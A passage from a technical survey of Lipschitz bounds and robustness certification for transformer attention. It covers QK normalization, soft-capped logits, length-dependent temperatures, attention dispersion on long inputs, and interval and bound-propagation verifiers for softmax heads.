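The slopes given for QK normalization apply to vectors that are already normalized, and the normalization itself can be steep. Near zero it divides a vector by almost exactly √ε, so with ε = 10⁻⁶ it magnifies small changes up to 1,000 times. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) shows that RMS normalization has a global Lipschitz bound when ε is positive, and that without ε a bound requires assuming that inputs stay away from zero. The steepness near zero means that adding QK normalization can worsen a worst-case bound.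 With width 4,096, head dimension 128, normalized block inputs and spectral norms of 1, a key's length is at most 64, so the logit slope in the query is at most 64/√128, or 5.7. Adding QK normalization cuts the logit range from 362 to 11.3 but raises the worst-case slope to 1,000. The slope falls below 5.7 only for queries whose RMS size exceeds about 0.18. For changes that only lengthen or shorten the query, the slope falls faster, with the cube of the query's length, as Tao and colleagues calculate. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that the official code of LipsFormer, a transformer built from Lipschitz components, sets ε to 0 in its QK normalization, which may make a finite bound impossible.

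QK-MAP has no such steep region. Its features are cosines and sines of angles, and a cosine–sine pair never moves further than its angle does. The features therefore change at most ‖W_p‖ times as fast as the block input, even near zero. At the same width and head dimension, with m = D/2 and all spectral norms equal to 1, the logit slope with respect to either token is at most 4. This applies to the version without the residual path. As with QK normalization, the values need a separate bound.

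### A bound for attention with limited vectors

Newhouse and colleagues, whose paper also circulates as *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, proved a bound in which the size of each vector appears explicitly. They measure a whole sequence of vectors by the largest RMS size of any vector in it. Write |q|, |k| and |v| for this size of the queries, keys and values, and let

F(q, k, v) = softmax(qkᵀ/d_h) v,

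where the softmax acts on each query's logits separately. For small changes Δq, Δk and Δv, the theorem states that

|ΔF| ≤ max(1, |v| · max(|q|, |k|)) · (|Δq| + |Δk| + |Δv|).

The proof follows the split into factors.

1. By the product rule, the output changes by A Δv + (ΔA) v, where A is the matrix of attention weights.
2. The weights in each row of A are positive and add up to 1, so the part A Δv is no larger than |Δv|.
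3. A logit changes by (Δq·k + q·Δk)/d_h. The dot product of two vectors with d_h entries is at most d_h times the product of their RMS sizes. The division by d_h cancels this factor, which leaves at most |Δq||k| + |q||Δk|.
4. For each query, the absolute changes in the weights add up to no more than the largest change in a logit. In the tie between two tokens, logit changes of 0.1 and −0.1 shift the weights by 0.05 each, 0.1 in all. So the part (ΔA) v is at most |v||k||Δq| + |v||q||Δk|.
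5. Adding both parts gives |Δv|, |Δq| and |Δk| the coefficients 1, |v||k| and |v||q|. The largest of the three is the bound.

With division by d_h, the logit range is |q||k|, which makes it easy to compare range and sensitivity.

| Size of queries | Size of keys | Size of values | Logit range | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
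| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Three of these heads have a range of 1, but their bounds are 1, 100 and 100. The head with long queries and short keys reaches its bound of 100 when two tokens with opposite values receive equal attention and their keys then move apart along the query. The output moves 100 times as far as the keys.

Most models divide the query-key dot product by √d_h rather than d_h, which makes the logit slope √d_h times larger. For vectors of size 1 and a head dimension of 128, this raises the bound from 1 to 11.3. Newhouse and colleagues give a formula for other scales, which in this case contains the factor 3.4, the square root of 11.3. That factor applies to changes in queries and keys that have already been multiplied by 3.4, so the factor for changes in the original vectors is 11.3.

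Each token supplies a query, a key and a value, so a change of size 1 in the tokens can change the inputs of F by a total of 3, even if the projections do not enlarge it. Newhouse and colleagues therefore divide the attention output by 3 to bring the bound back to 1. The theorem also assumes limits on |q|, |k| and |v|. QK normalization could provide the limits on queries and keys, but Newhouse and colleagues use no normalization layers and derive all three limits from the norms of the weight matrices, layer by layer.

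### Attention with a bound for all inputs

Two designs achieve a global Lipschitz bound without limiting the size of the tokens. In the first, Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021, *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*) divide the logits by a number computed from the current input. They prove that attention has a Lipschitz bound if this divisor keeps the logits within a fixed range, is large enough relative to the undivided logits' slope times the size of the input, and does not change too quickly. Limiting the range of the logits meets only the first of these conditions.

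For transformers, their LipschitzNorm replaces division by √d_h with division by

max(UK, UV, KV),

where K is the length of the longest key, V the length of the longest value, and U the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all the queries. If the values become very long, the divisor grows with them and the logits shrink. The attention weights then shift less, which makes up for the longer vectors they multiply. In the zero-token example with tokens 0, M and −M, the slope comes to about 0.8 for every M.

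The resulting bound for one head is e^√3 + 2√6, or about 10.6, when there are as many queries as keys. It holds for every input, with input and output measured by the Euclidean length of the whole sequence of vectors. The drawback is that attention becomes nearly uniform on long sequences. With n queries of equal length, U is √n times that length, so no logit can exceed 1/√n. For 1,000 tokens, the largest possible logit is 0.03, and no token can receive more than 1.07 times the weight of another. Dasoulas and colleagues developed the method for graph networks, where each node attends only to its neighbours, so they compute the divisor within each neighbourhood. In a 20-layer graph attention network, the gradients of the attention weights reached the order of 10⁸ without LipschitzNorm and stayed stable with it.

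Kim and colleagues changed the logit itself. Their L2 attention uses

s = −‖q − k‖² / √d_h,

so a head attends to keys that are close to its query. In the example with tokens 0, 10 and −10, with queries and keys equal to the tokens and d_h = 1, the first token's logits are 0, −100 and −100. The token attends almost entirely to itself, and raising it to 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, where dot-product attention moved by 0.67. Large tokens cause no trouble because the weight of a distant key vanishes exponentially, much faster than its value grows.

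A global bound requires two more changes. Queries and keys must share one projection matrix, because Kim and colleagues show that L2 attention with two arbitrary matrices has no global bound. The head's output must also be multiplied by a further matrix built from the shared one. The proof relies on this step, which Kim and colleagues consider nearly harmless in practice. The resulting bound depends on the weight matrices and the number of tokens, but not on the size of the tokens. For one head of dimension 64, with 1,000 tokens and spectral norms of 1, it is about 74.

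A finite logit range is neither necessary nor sufficient for a global bound on attention's sensitivity. L2 attention has a global Lipschitz bound even though its logits have no lower limit, while soft-capped dot-product attention has a finite logit range but no global Lipschitz bound.

### Bounds for tokens of limited size

Ordinary attention has a Lipschitz bound when its inputs are bounded. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021) proved this in *On the Regularity of Attention* by treating a sequence of tokens as a probability distribution. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (Brown, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) also explicitly limits its coverage of transformers to tokens from a bounded set.

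For most transformers this is a mild restriction, because they normalize the inputs of each attention block. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, considered n tokens with a length of at most R each. Write B for R²‖W_qW_kᵀ‖/√d_h, the logit range that such inputs guarantee. Their bound for a head is

L ≤ √3 · ‖W_v‖ · √(n + (4n + 1)B²).

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, improved the constant to obtain

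L ≤ ‖W_v‖ · √n · (1 + 2B).

With R = 64, a head dimension of 128 and spectral norms of 1, B is 362. For 1,024 tokens, the first formula gives about 40,000 and the second about 23,000. Sequence length n enters as √n. Castin and colleagues confirmed this rate with constructed inputs, but on ordinary text the sensitivity of attention layers in the language model BERT grew more like the fourth root of n.

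B appears directly in these formulas only because it is computed from the token lengths and weight norms, which also limit the logit slope. Shrinking the query and key matrices until B falls from 362 to 50 lowers the second bound from 23,000 to about 3,200, but capping the logits at 50 does not justify replacing 362 with 50 in the formulas.

Castin and colleagues also observe that RMS normalization followed by attention is the same as projecting each token onto the unit sphere and then applying attention with rescaled weights, so their bound applies with R = 1. This bounds attention as a function of the normalized tokens, so a bound in terms of the tokens before normalization must also include the slope of the normalization.

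Typical sensitivity can be far below the worst case. Castin and colleagues examined how local sensitivity changes when all tokens in a fixed set are scaled up by the same factor. For almost every starting set, it settles at no more than about ‖W_v‖√n, however large the tokens become. This happens because the logits grow with the square of the factor, so each query puts nearly all its weight on its best match and the softmax slope falls exponentially, more than offsetting the growth in the logit slope. The exceptions are sets in which a query has an exact tie for its best match, including those with Kim and colleagues' zero token, whose logits are all equal.

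Yudin and colleagues built this effect into a bound. At a given input, they show that the sensitivity of a head is at most

‖W_v‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖² · ‖W_qW_kᵀ‖/√d_h · σ),

where P is the matrix of attention weights, X the matrix of all tokens, and σ the largest softmax slope among the queries. If p₁ and p₂ are the largest and second-largest weights for a query, its softmax slope is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This is 1/2 when two tokens share all the weight, 1/n when n tokens have equal weights, and 0 when one token takes everything.

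For the three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives 0.39. Doubling the logits lowers the softmax slope to 0.22, but the logits also move twice as far for the same change in the query, so the product rises slightly, from 0.39 to 0.43. Doubling them again raises the top weight to 0.982 and lowers the product to 0.14.

Yudin and colleagues found that their bound was tighter than earlier ones for the image model ViT-L on 5,000 ImageNet images, each cut into 196 tokens. They also trained a smaller model, ViT-B, with a penalty on the softmax slope. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 13.1 to 18.9 percent under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 4/255, but fell from 91.1 to 88.8 percent on unaltered images. This is evidence that the softmax slope affects robustness in practice, but it does not provide a certificate.

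A certificate could use the formula only with a bound on the softmax slope that holds for every input in the stated set, since a clear preference at the original input may turn into a tie nearby. Bounds on the logits over that set can rule out such a tie. If one token's logit stays at least 10 above those of 99 others, its weight stays above 0.995 and the softmax slope below 0.01. Logits confined between −B and B allow a lead of at most 2B, so a lead of 10 requires B to be at least 5. Headwise RMS normalization at head dimension 64 gives B = 8, which is large enough. If B = 1, such a lead is impossible, and low sensitivity has to come from spreading attention so that no token gets much weight.

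### What quadratic constraints gain

Quadratic constraints can use the direction in which each quantity moves, which a product of worst cases ignores. For the softmax, Nair's constant yields a constraint that holds for any two sets of logits. If Δs is the difference between the logits and Δa the difference between the resulting weights, then at temperature 1

Δa · Δs ≥ 2‖Δa‖².

This constraint implies the Lipschitz bound of 1/2 and is stronger. Suppose one token's logit rises by 0.1 and another's falls by 0.1. The Lipschitz bound alone would allow the weights to move by up to 0.07 in any direction, even towards the token whose logit fell. The constraint rules out that shift, because it would make Δa · Δs negative. The constraint holds for logits of any size, so it does not require a soft cap or QK normalization.

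The dot product is different. The equation s√d_h = q·k is already quadratic, and a semidefinite program can include it directly. But the program's eigenvalue condition only ensures that (q·k)² is at most ‖q‖²‖k‖². If nothing limits the lengths, the matrix entry for q·k can take any value, and the program may return no finite bound. QK normalization supplies what is missing. With unit gains, ‖q‖² ≤ d_h and ‖k‖² ≤ d_h hold for every input, and both conditions are themselves quadratic. They also limit how far a logit moves between two inputs:

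(Δs)² ≤ 2‖Δq‖² + 2‖Δk‖²,

where q and k are the normalized vectors. A soft cap supplies only |s| ≤ c, which confines the logit to an interval without tying its movement to that of the query and key.

The weighted average of the values is also a product of two varying quantities, so the program needs bounds on the values too. It can also use the constraint that the changes in the weights sum to zero. Suppose two tokens have the values 10 and 9.9, and 0.05 of the weight moves from one to the other. Multiplying the total absolute change in the weights, 0.1, by the largest value gives a possible output change of 1. The actual change is 0.005, because it depends only on the difference between the values. A quadratic-constraint analysis can account for this if it includes the zero-sum constraint.

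QK normalization then needs its own constraint, because it is another nonlinear step between the tokens and the logits. A constraint valid for all inputs must allow for the slope of 1/√ε near zero. Using a smaller slope requires proof that the queries and keys stay away from zero for every input in the set, just as a tighter constraint on tanh requires proof that its input stays within an interval.

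## Mathematical results on how sharply bounded logits let attention focus

A limit on the logits also limits how much attention a head can give to any one token. A token's weight is highest when its own logit is B and the logits of the other n − 1 tokens are all −B. It then receives exp(B) / (exp(B) + (n − 1) exp(−B)), an expression that Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, used to prove limits on what transformers can compute. Dividing top and bottom by exp(B) gives a ceiling on every attention weight:

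a_max = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−2B)).

### One inequality for sensitivity and focus

The same ceiling limits the softmax slope. The weights respond to small changes in the logits through the matrix diag(a) − aaᵀ, where diag(a) has the attention weights on its diagonal, and the slope is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. Subtracting aaᵀ cannot raise that eigenvalue, so the slope is at most the largest weight. Together with Nair's constant of 1/2, this gives at temperature 1

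softmax slope ≤ min(1/2, a_max).

This bound is nearly tight. If two tokens have logit B and all others have −B, the slope is 1/(2 + (n − 2)e^(−2B)), which is close to the bound unless a_max is near 1/2. Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) derived a similar bound that shrinks with length in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*. For B = 1 and 1,000 tokens, their bound is 0.0074 and a_max is 0.0073. They also state a limit of 1/(4T) at temperature T, which is too low because it is half of Nair's constant. At temperature 1, the largest possible entry of the matrix is 1/4, but its largest eigenvalue can reach 1/2.

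The ceiling therefore improves a certificate only when a_max is below 1/2, which means that no token can receive half of the head's attention. Tightening the general bound tenfold requires a ceiling of 5 percent, and so a B of at most 2.0 for 1,000 tokens or 4.4 for 131,072 tokens, a common maximum length for language models.

| Range B | Tokens n | Ceiling on a weight | Bound on softmax slope | Weight of a token at B if all others are at 0 |
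|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.73% | 0.0073 | 0.27% |
| 1 | 131,072 | 0.006% | 0.00006 | 0.002% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 96% | 0.5 | 13% |
| 5 | 131,072 | 14% | 0.14 | 0.11% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 8 | 131,072 | 98.5% | 0.5 | 2.2% |
| 11.3 | 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.5 | 99% |
| 11.3 | 131,072 | over 99.99% | 0.5 | 38% |

With B = 1 and 1,000 tokens, the slope is 68 times smaller than the general bound, but the head cannot retrieve anything by itself. If the token it needs has the value 1 and all others have the value 0, the output is at most 0.0073. A later layer could multiply this by 136 to recover the full value. That would also multiply the layer's Lipschitz bound by 136, which more than cancels the 68-fold reduction, and amplify whatever the other 999 tokens contribute.

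Headwise normalization with head dimension 128 and unit gains gives B = 11.3, and the ceiling then drops below 1/2 only beyond 6.7 billion tokens. With head dimension 64, B is 8 and the threshold is 8.9 million tokens. Soft caps of 50 and layerwise normalization allow even wider ranges. At realistic lengths, the ceiling doesn't improve a certificate for any of these methods.

### Where the other logits lie

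To give one token 90 percent of the attention, a head must raise its logit above all the others by ln(9(n − 1)), which is 9.1 for 1,000 tokens and 14.0 for 131,072. If every distractor (a token the head should ignore) has a logit of −B, then B needs to be only half of this lead, or about 4.6 for 1,000 tokens and 7.0 for 131,072. If the distractors have logits of 0, B must be at least as large as the full lead.

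Distractors with logits near 0 are the more realistic case. Suppose a head must be able to pick out any one of m tokens, using a query that points along that token's key. If the keys have equal length, the average cosine between two different keys is at least −1/(m − 1), because the squared length of the sum of all m keys cannot be negative. When m is large, the distractors' logits therefore average about 0 or more. Headwise normalization with B = 11.3 then gives the target only about 38 percent of the attention at 131,072 tokens. If the keys point in random directions, the distractors' logits vary around 0 with a variance of about 1. Those above 0 gain more weight than those below 0 lose, so the target's share falls to about 28 percent.

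Learned query and key gains of about 1.11 each can make up the difference by raising B from 11.3 to 14.0. But Tao and colleagues point out that because all tokens share these gains, the gains cannot restore the separate temperature that each query's length provides in standard attention. A normalized query can spread its attention only through its direction.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, studied the same limit through the number of tokens a head must keep in memory to approximate its output. If the values have at most unit length, a number of tokens proportional to e^B is always enough to reach a fixed accuracy with probability two thirds for any one query, where B is the range that the vector lengths allow. If all cosines between queries and keys lie between a and b, none of the n tokens gets more than e^((b−a)B)/n of the attention.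 When a and b are close to 0, a random sample of the tokens suffices, and its size does not depend on n. The head then cannot be relying on any particular token, because its output stays approximately the same when most tokens are removed at random.

Almost all measured cosines were small in three language models with about 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral 3), excluding the first token, which tends to attract attention whatever it contains. With B = 11.3 and cosines between −0.3 and 0.3, for example, no token could get more than 0.7 percent of the attention at 131,072 tokens. However, the measured a and b leave out the most extreme 0.1 percent of query-key pairs at each end. At the upper end, this excludes about 131 keys per query at this length, and the token a retrieval head should attend to may well be one of them. The measurements therefore describe typical distractors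 better than the best match, and they don't provide a range that a proof can use.

### Dispersion in longer inputs

For any fixed B, the ceiling approaches 0 as n grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) call this dispersion in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* and prove that it also affects transformers that have no mechanism for limiting logits. Their argument has three steps.

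1. A model with a finite vocabulary receives input vectors from a finite set, which lies within a bounded region.
2. Feedforward layers are continuous and attention outputs are weighted averages, so each layer keeps the vectors within some bounded region, whatever the number of tokens.
3. The logits therefore have a finite range that does not depend on n, and every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

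The theorem assumes a temperature above zero and heads that attend to the whole input. It would not apply if heads were restricted to nearby tokens or if the model included a discontinuous layer. Dispersion therefore occurs even without QK normalization, but normalization can make it begin at shorter input lengths by reducing the range of the logits.

The range of logits that a trained model uses can be much smaller than the range it could reach. Veličković and colleagues gave two versions of the language model Gemma about 4,000 tokens of code and measured the spread between each head's lowest and highest logits. The spread ran from 2.28 to 14.78 in the smaller version, with an average of 5.69, and from 0.09 to 32.74 in the larger one, with an average of 5.82. Among 4,000 tokens, a single token can receive at most 7 percent of the attention when the spread is 5.69 and at most 99.8 percent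 when it is 14.78. Setting B = 11.3 allows a spread of 22.6, which is well above the average in both versions but below the 32.74 of the widest head in the larger one.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6 percent of the time on sets of 16, 53.8 percent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 percent on sets of 16,384. Lowering the temperature whenever attention was too diffuse raised the last two figures only slightly, to 57.7 and 14.0 percent. The limited range of the logits explains only part of the decline, because in large sets the wrong item often has the largest logit, and even a temperature of zero would select that item.

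The ceiling also applies to groups of tokens, so K relevant tokens can together receive at most K/(K + (n − K)e^(−2B)) of the attention. With B = 1, a relevant passage of 100 tokens among 131,072 gets at most 0.56 percent. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) proves more generally that a growing number of distant tokens eventually takes all the attention from a fixed group of nearby ones. The proof covers only cases where the gap between the logits of nearby and distant tokens does not grow with the number of distant tokens.

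### What dispersion does to a whole transformer

Hahn extended the argument from one head to a complete transformer. If one input symbol other than the last changes, the final activation at the last position changes by at most a constant divided by n. A certificate needs this kind of robustness guarantee, and Hahn presents it as generalizing an earlier result on the robustness of attention. The bound also limits what the model can do. To solve PARITY, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones, the model has to change its answer whenever one bit changes. On long strings, changing a bit before the last one barely changes the activation, so the model's predictions approach chance. For strings with two types of brackets, the model's average prediction error stays above the best achievable by a fixed amount.

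The constant in Hahn's guarantee is too large for the guarantee to be useful at any feasible input length. For H heads and L layers, it is H^L · C^(2L) times the change in the symbol's input vector, where C is 2(1 + e^(2B) + ℓ) and ℓ is the Lipschitz bound of the feedforward layers. With B = 1, ℓ = 1, 12 layers and 12 heads, this multiplier is about 3 × 10⁴³. Hahn's calculation also leaves out the change in the attention weights. Including it would enlarge the constant but preserve the 1/n rate. Hahn cautions that the results are asymptotic and do not settle what practical models can do.

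Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed how a transformer can get around the limit. They built one by hand that solves PARITY at every length, although its confidence falls towards 50 percent as the strings grow. Adding layer normalization with ε = 0 makes the model as confident as desired, because it amplifies even a tiny difference to a fixed size. With a positive ε, Hahn's result applies again and confidence declines with length. High confidence on long strings thus depends on the same unlimited steepness near zero that obstructs a certificate.

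Their simpler task, FIRST, asks whether the first bit of a string is 1. In one model they analyse, the first token has a logit of c and all others have logits of 0. If the other tokens' values also contribute to the output, the model answers correctly for every string of length n only if c exceeds ln(n − 1), so that the first token gets more than half of the attention. The model can meet this condition for up to about 3,000 tokens with B = 8 and about 82,000 with B = 11.3. Chiang and Cholak suggest that training makes the logits just large enough for the lengths in the training data. Their transformers trained on strings of up to 10 bits did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000.

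Sharper attention does not help with every task. Hahn also proved that hard attention, where each head attends only to the token with the highest logit, cannot solve PARITY for long strings, because fixing a small share of the bits can make the model's output independent of most of the rest.

### Temperatures that depend on length

To remedy this, Chiang and Cholak multiply the logits by ln n, which is the same as setting the temperature to 1/ln n. In the FIRST example with c = 1, the first token then receives n/(2n − 1) of the attention, just over half at any length. With this change, their transformers learned FIRST perfectly from every training length they tried. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, the change raised BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 11.4 to 12.4 when they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. It made no significant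 difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths.

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, let a language model with 162 million parameters learn a separate logit multiplier for each length n up to 1,024 tokens. The learned multipliers closely followed a logarithm, which led to Scalable-Softmax. This method multiplies the logits by s ln n, with s learned separately for each head. As n grows, the top token receives nearly all the attention if its original logit exceeds the runner-up's by more than 1/s, and every weight goes to 0 if all the original logits lie within 1/s of each other. Henry and colleagues' starting scale is also logarithmic in sequence length, but it does not increase for a longer input.

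A length-dependent temperature restores focus by widening the range again. If the original logits lie between −B₀ and B₀, the scaled ones have the range

B = B₀ · s · ln n.

For cosines, B₀ is 1. Suppose one of 131,072 tokens has cosine 1 and the others have cosine 0. Putting 90 percent of the attention on that token takes s = 1.19, which makes B 14.0, the same value as before. The weights can then move up to 7 times as far as the cosines, compared with at most half as far without scaling, a 14-fold increase in sensitivity. This factor grows only logarithmically with length, more slowly than the √n already in the general bounds for attention. If an attacker may insert or delete tokens, the temperature also changes, and a certificate has to cover that change.

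The scale has to grow faster when competing tokens are closer to the best match. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified model in which each token has cosine 1 with itself and the same cosine ρ with every other token. The cosines are multiplied by γ ln n. If γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), attention becomes uniform and, without a residual connection, a single layer makes all tokens point the same way. Above that value, each token attends only to itself, so no information passes between tokens. For ρ = 0.5, the boundary is γ = 2. The scale should therefore grow in proportion to ln n when the gap between the best match and its competitors stays fixed. If the logits are instead independent Gaussian random numbers, the critical scale is √(ln n).

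When new tokens can resemble the query ever more closely, the gap shrinks as the input gets longer. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that, for keys distributed at random over a sphere in d dimensions, the scale must grow like n^(2/(d−1)) for a few of the closest keys to keep a substantial share of the attention. That is √n for d = 5, and the exponent falls as d rises. If the scale grows faster, a single key receives all the attention, and if it grows more slowly, no key keeps a substantial share. According to Bruno and colleagues, the logarithmic and polynomial laws are compatible because the models differ in how the competing keys are arranged. A designer choosing B for a certificate must therefore make assumptions about how closely the distractors may resemble the query, as well as how many there are.

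### What Lipschitz-bounded transformers can represent

The ceiling applies to a single head, and a deep network might compensate for it. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, proved that for any function obeying certain Lipschitz bounds and any tolerance, some transformer built to obey the same bounds stays within that tolerance of the function on every input. The functions take a query token and a context of other tokens and return a single number. When the query changes, the number may change by at most the distance the query moves. When the context changes, it may change by at most C times the Wasserstein-1 distance between the old and new contexts. For contexts of equal length, this is the smallest average distance the tokens have to move to turn one context into the other.

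The theorem assumes that all tokens come from a closed and bounded set, and it lets the network be as wide and deep as necessary. Each attention layer changes the query x to

x − η Σⱼ aⱼAyⱼ,

where the yⱼ are the context tokens, the logits are x·Ayⱼ, and the same matrix A produces both logits and values. The step size η may be at most 2 divided by the square of the greatest length that Ay can have. A large A allows sharp attention but forces small steps. If Ay can have a length of 10, then η is at most 0.02, and one layer can move the query by no more than 0.2. A network can therefore combine sharp attention with a bounded response to the query by spreading the work over many layers.

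The limit on the context is more restrictive for retrieval. Moving one of n tokens by a distance r changes the average by at most r/n, so the output may change by at most Cr/n. If a function returns a feature of one matching token, its output has to change by the full r when that token moves by r. The theorem therefore covers such retrieval only if C is at least n, and no fixed C is large enough for every length. The theorem's guarantee does not depend on the number of tokens, but for a fixed C the functions it covers have the same 1/n limit on a single token's influence that Hahn derived from bounded logits.

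Furuya and colleagues also point out obstacles to using their design for certificates. The permitted step size depends on which vectors can reach each layer, and this is hard to estimate precisely. Their proof builds complicated functions by taking maxima and minima of simpler ones, a method that does not extend directly to functions that output several numbers.

The theorem concerns what some choice of weights can do, but training has to find those weights by small improvements from a random start. For example, Chiang and Cholak constructed weights that solve PARITY at every length, yet transformers with the same numbers of layers and heads failed to learn it under all the training settings they tried. When they varied a single weight in their solution, the prediction error oscillated so rapidly that even a small displacement would make it hard for gradient descent to return to the solution.

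## Tests with verifiers on trained attention heads

A verifier takes one trained network, one input and a set of allowed changes to that input, and tries to prove that the output stays acceptable under every change in the set. General sensitivity formulas must hold for every head with given norms, but a verifier can use the actual weights and input. For example, it may be able to prove that a head attends most to the same token under every allowed change. Whether a guaranteed logit range B helps depends on how far the logits move under those changes.

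### How a verifier bounds one head

The simplest method works with intervals.

1. Compute an interval for every entry of the queries, keys and values over the allowed inputs.
2. For each entry of a query and the matching entry of a key, take the smallest and largest of the four products of interval endpoints. Adding these up over the entries and dividing by √d_h gives an interval for the logit.
3. Convert the logit intervals into intervals for the attention weights. A token's weight is smallest when its own logit is at the bottom of its interval and all the others are at the top, and largest in the opposite case.
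4. Multiply the weights by the values and add up the results.

In the earlier example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 and values 10, 0 and −10 gave an output of 5.75. If every entry of the query and keys can change by up to 0.1 and the values stay fixed, each query entry lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the logit intervals are 1.62 to 2.42, 0.61 to 1.41 and −0.40 to 0.40, each 0.8 wide. Token 1's weight is at least 0.475 and token 3's is at most 0.178, so the output is at least 4.75 − 1.78 = 2.97.

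The true minimum is 4.07. The interval bound is lower because it combines worst cases that cannot occur together. Token 1 reaches its smallest weight only when token 2's logit is high, and token 3 reaches its largest weight only when token 2's logit is low. Removing this contradiction raises the bound to 3.35. The rest of the gap arises because the method lets each logit reach its worst value separately, although all three depend on the same query.

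Bound propagation methods such as CROWN, a widely used verifier, reduce these losses by bounding each quantity with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, set out how this works for the query-key product. If q lies between q⁻ and q⁺ and k between k⁻ and k⁺, then

qk ≤ k⁺q + q⁻k − q⁻k⁺.

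The right-hand side is a plane above the curved surface qk, and it overshoots by exactly (q − q⁻)(k⁺ − k). The largest possible overshoot is the product of the two interval widths, regardless of the sizes of q and k, so doubling both widths quadruples it. A soft cap cannot reduce this error because it acts after the product. QK normalization can, because for small changes it roughly divides the widths by the RMS size of the query or key, which narrows the intervals of long vectors and widens those of short ones.

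The verifier then bounds the softmax with linear functions that are valid on the logit intervals, and again uses planes to bound the products of attention weights and values.

### Logit width and logit range

Wide logit intervals quickly make the result useless. In the three-token example, the query and keys all have an RMS size of 1, so RMS normalization with unit gains would leave them unchanged and guarantee that every logit lies between −B and B, where B = √4 = 2. A verifier can then clip each logit interval to [−2, 2]. The table gives the tightest output bounds that follow from the logit intervals, with and without this clipping.

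| Logit intervals of tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Logit width | Output bounds | Output bounds after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 to 2.42, 0.61 to 1.41, −0.40 to 0.40 | 0.8 | 3.35 to 7.69 | 3.35 to 6.79 |
| 1 to 3, 0 to 2, −1 to 1 | 2 | 0 to 9.19 | 0 to 8.02 |
| 0 to 4, −1 to 3, −2 to 2 | 4 | −7.30 to 9.88 | −7.30 to 9.19 |
| −2 to 6, −3 to 5, −4 to 4 | 8 | −9.94 to 10.00 | −9.47 to 9.47 |

At a width of 2, the bounds no longer prove that the output is positive. At a width of 8, they cover almost the whole range between the smallest and largest values, and it is clear without a verifier that the output lies in that range.

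Clipping changes only intervals that extend beyond the range. In the first three rows it lowers the upper bound, because token 1's logit is already at its maximum of 2 and cannot rise. The lower bound depends mainly on how far token 1's logit can fall and token 3's can rise, and neither limit goes beyond the range. With B = 11.3 and logits of ordinary size, an interval 1 or 2 wide will usually lie well within the range, and clipping then has no effect.

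In the last row, clipping leaves all three tokens with the same interval, −2 to 2, so the bounds no longer reflect which token the head attends to most. Because the logits could all be equal, the bounds include the plain average of the values, here 0, whatever B is. A very small B keeps the output near that average (within 0.69 of it for B = 0.1), but a head with that range can hardly attend to one token more than another.

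The logit range is still worth supplying to a verifier when earlier layers have inflated the intervals. After RMS normalization with unit gains, each query and key vector has length √d_h, so no entry exceeds √d_h in size. Interval arithmetic bounds each entry separately and allows all of them to be that large at once, which the fixed length rules out. For a head dimension of 128, this gives logits of up to 128 × 128/√128, or 1,448, where the true limit is √128, or 11.3.

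A soft cap also narrows the intervals of large logits. Because c tanh(s/c) rises with s, a verifier can apply it to both endpoints. With c = 50, an interval from 90 to 110 becomes 47.3 to 48.8, so its width falls from 20 to 1.5. But the cap reduces the lead over other tokens. If a competing token's logit lies between 40 and 60, the guaranteed lead falls from 30 to 5.7.

### The exact optimum over a box of logits

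Once a verifier has an interval for each logit, it no longer needs to approximate the softmax. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, showed how to compute the exact minimum of

Σⱼ cⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

over all logits in their intervals, where the coefficients cⱼ come from the values and the later layers. Write yⱼ for exp(sⱼ) and vary only yᵢ. The expression becomes (cᵢyᵢ + A)/(yᵢ + D), where A and D do not depend on yᵢ. The slope of this function has the same sign everywhere, so moving the logit to one end of its interval never raises the value. Repeating this for each logit shows that some combination of endpoints attains the minimum.

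With K tokens there are 2^K such combinations, but sorting reduces the number to check to K + 1. At the minimum, tokens with coefficients below the optimal value should have as much weight as possible, and those above it as little as possible. The algorithm therefore sorts the coefficients from smallest to largest and, for each m from 0 to K, sets the first m logits to their upper bounds and the rest to their lower bounds. With running sums, each trial takes constant time, so the total time grows like K log K.

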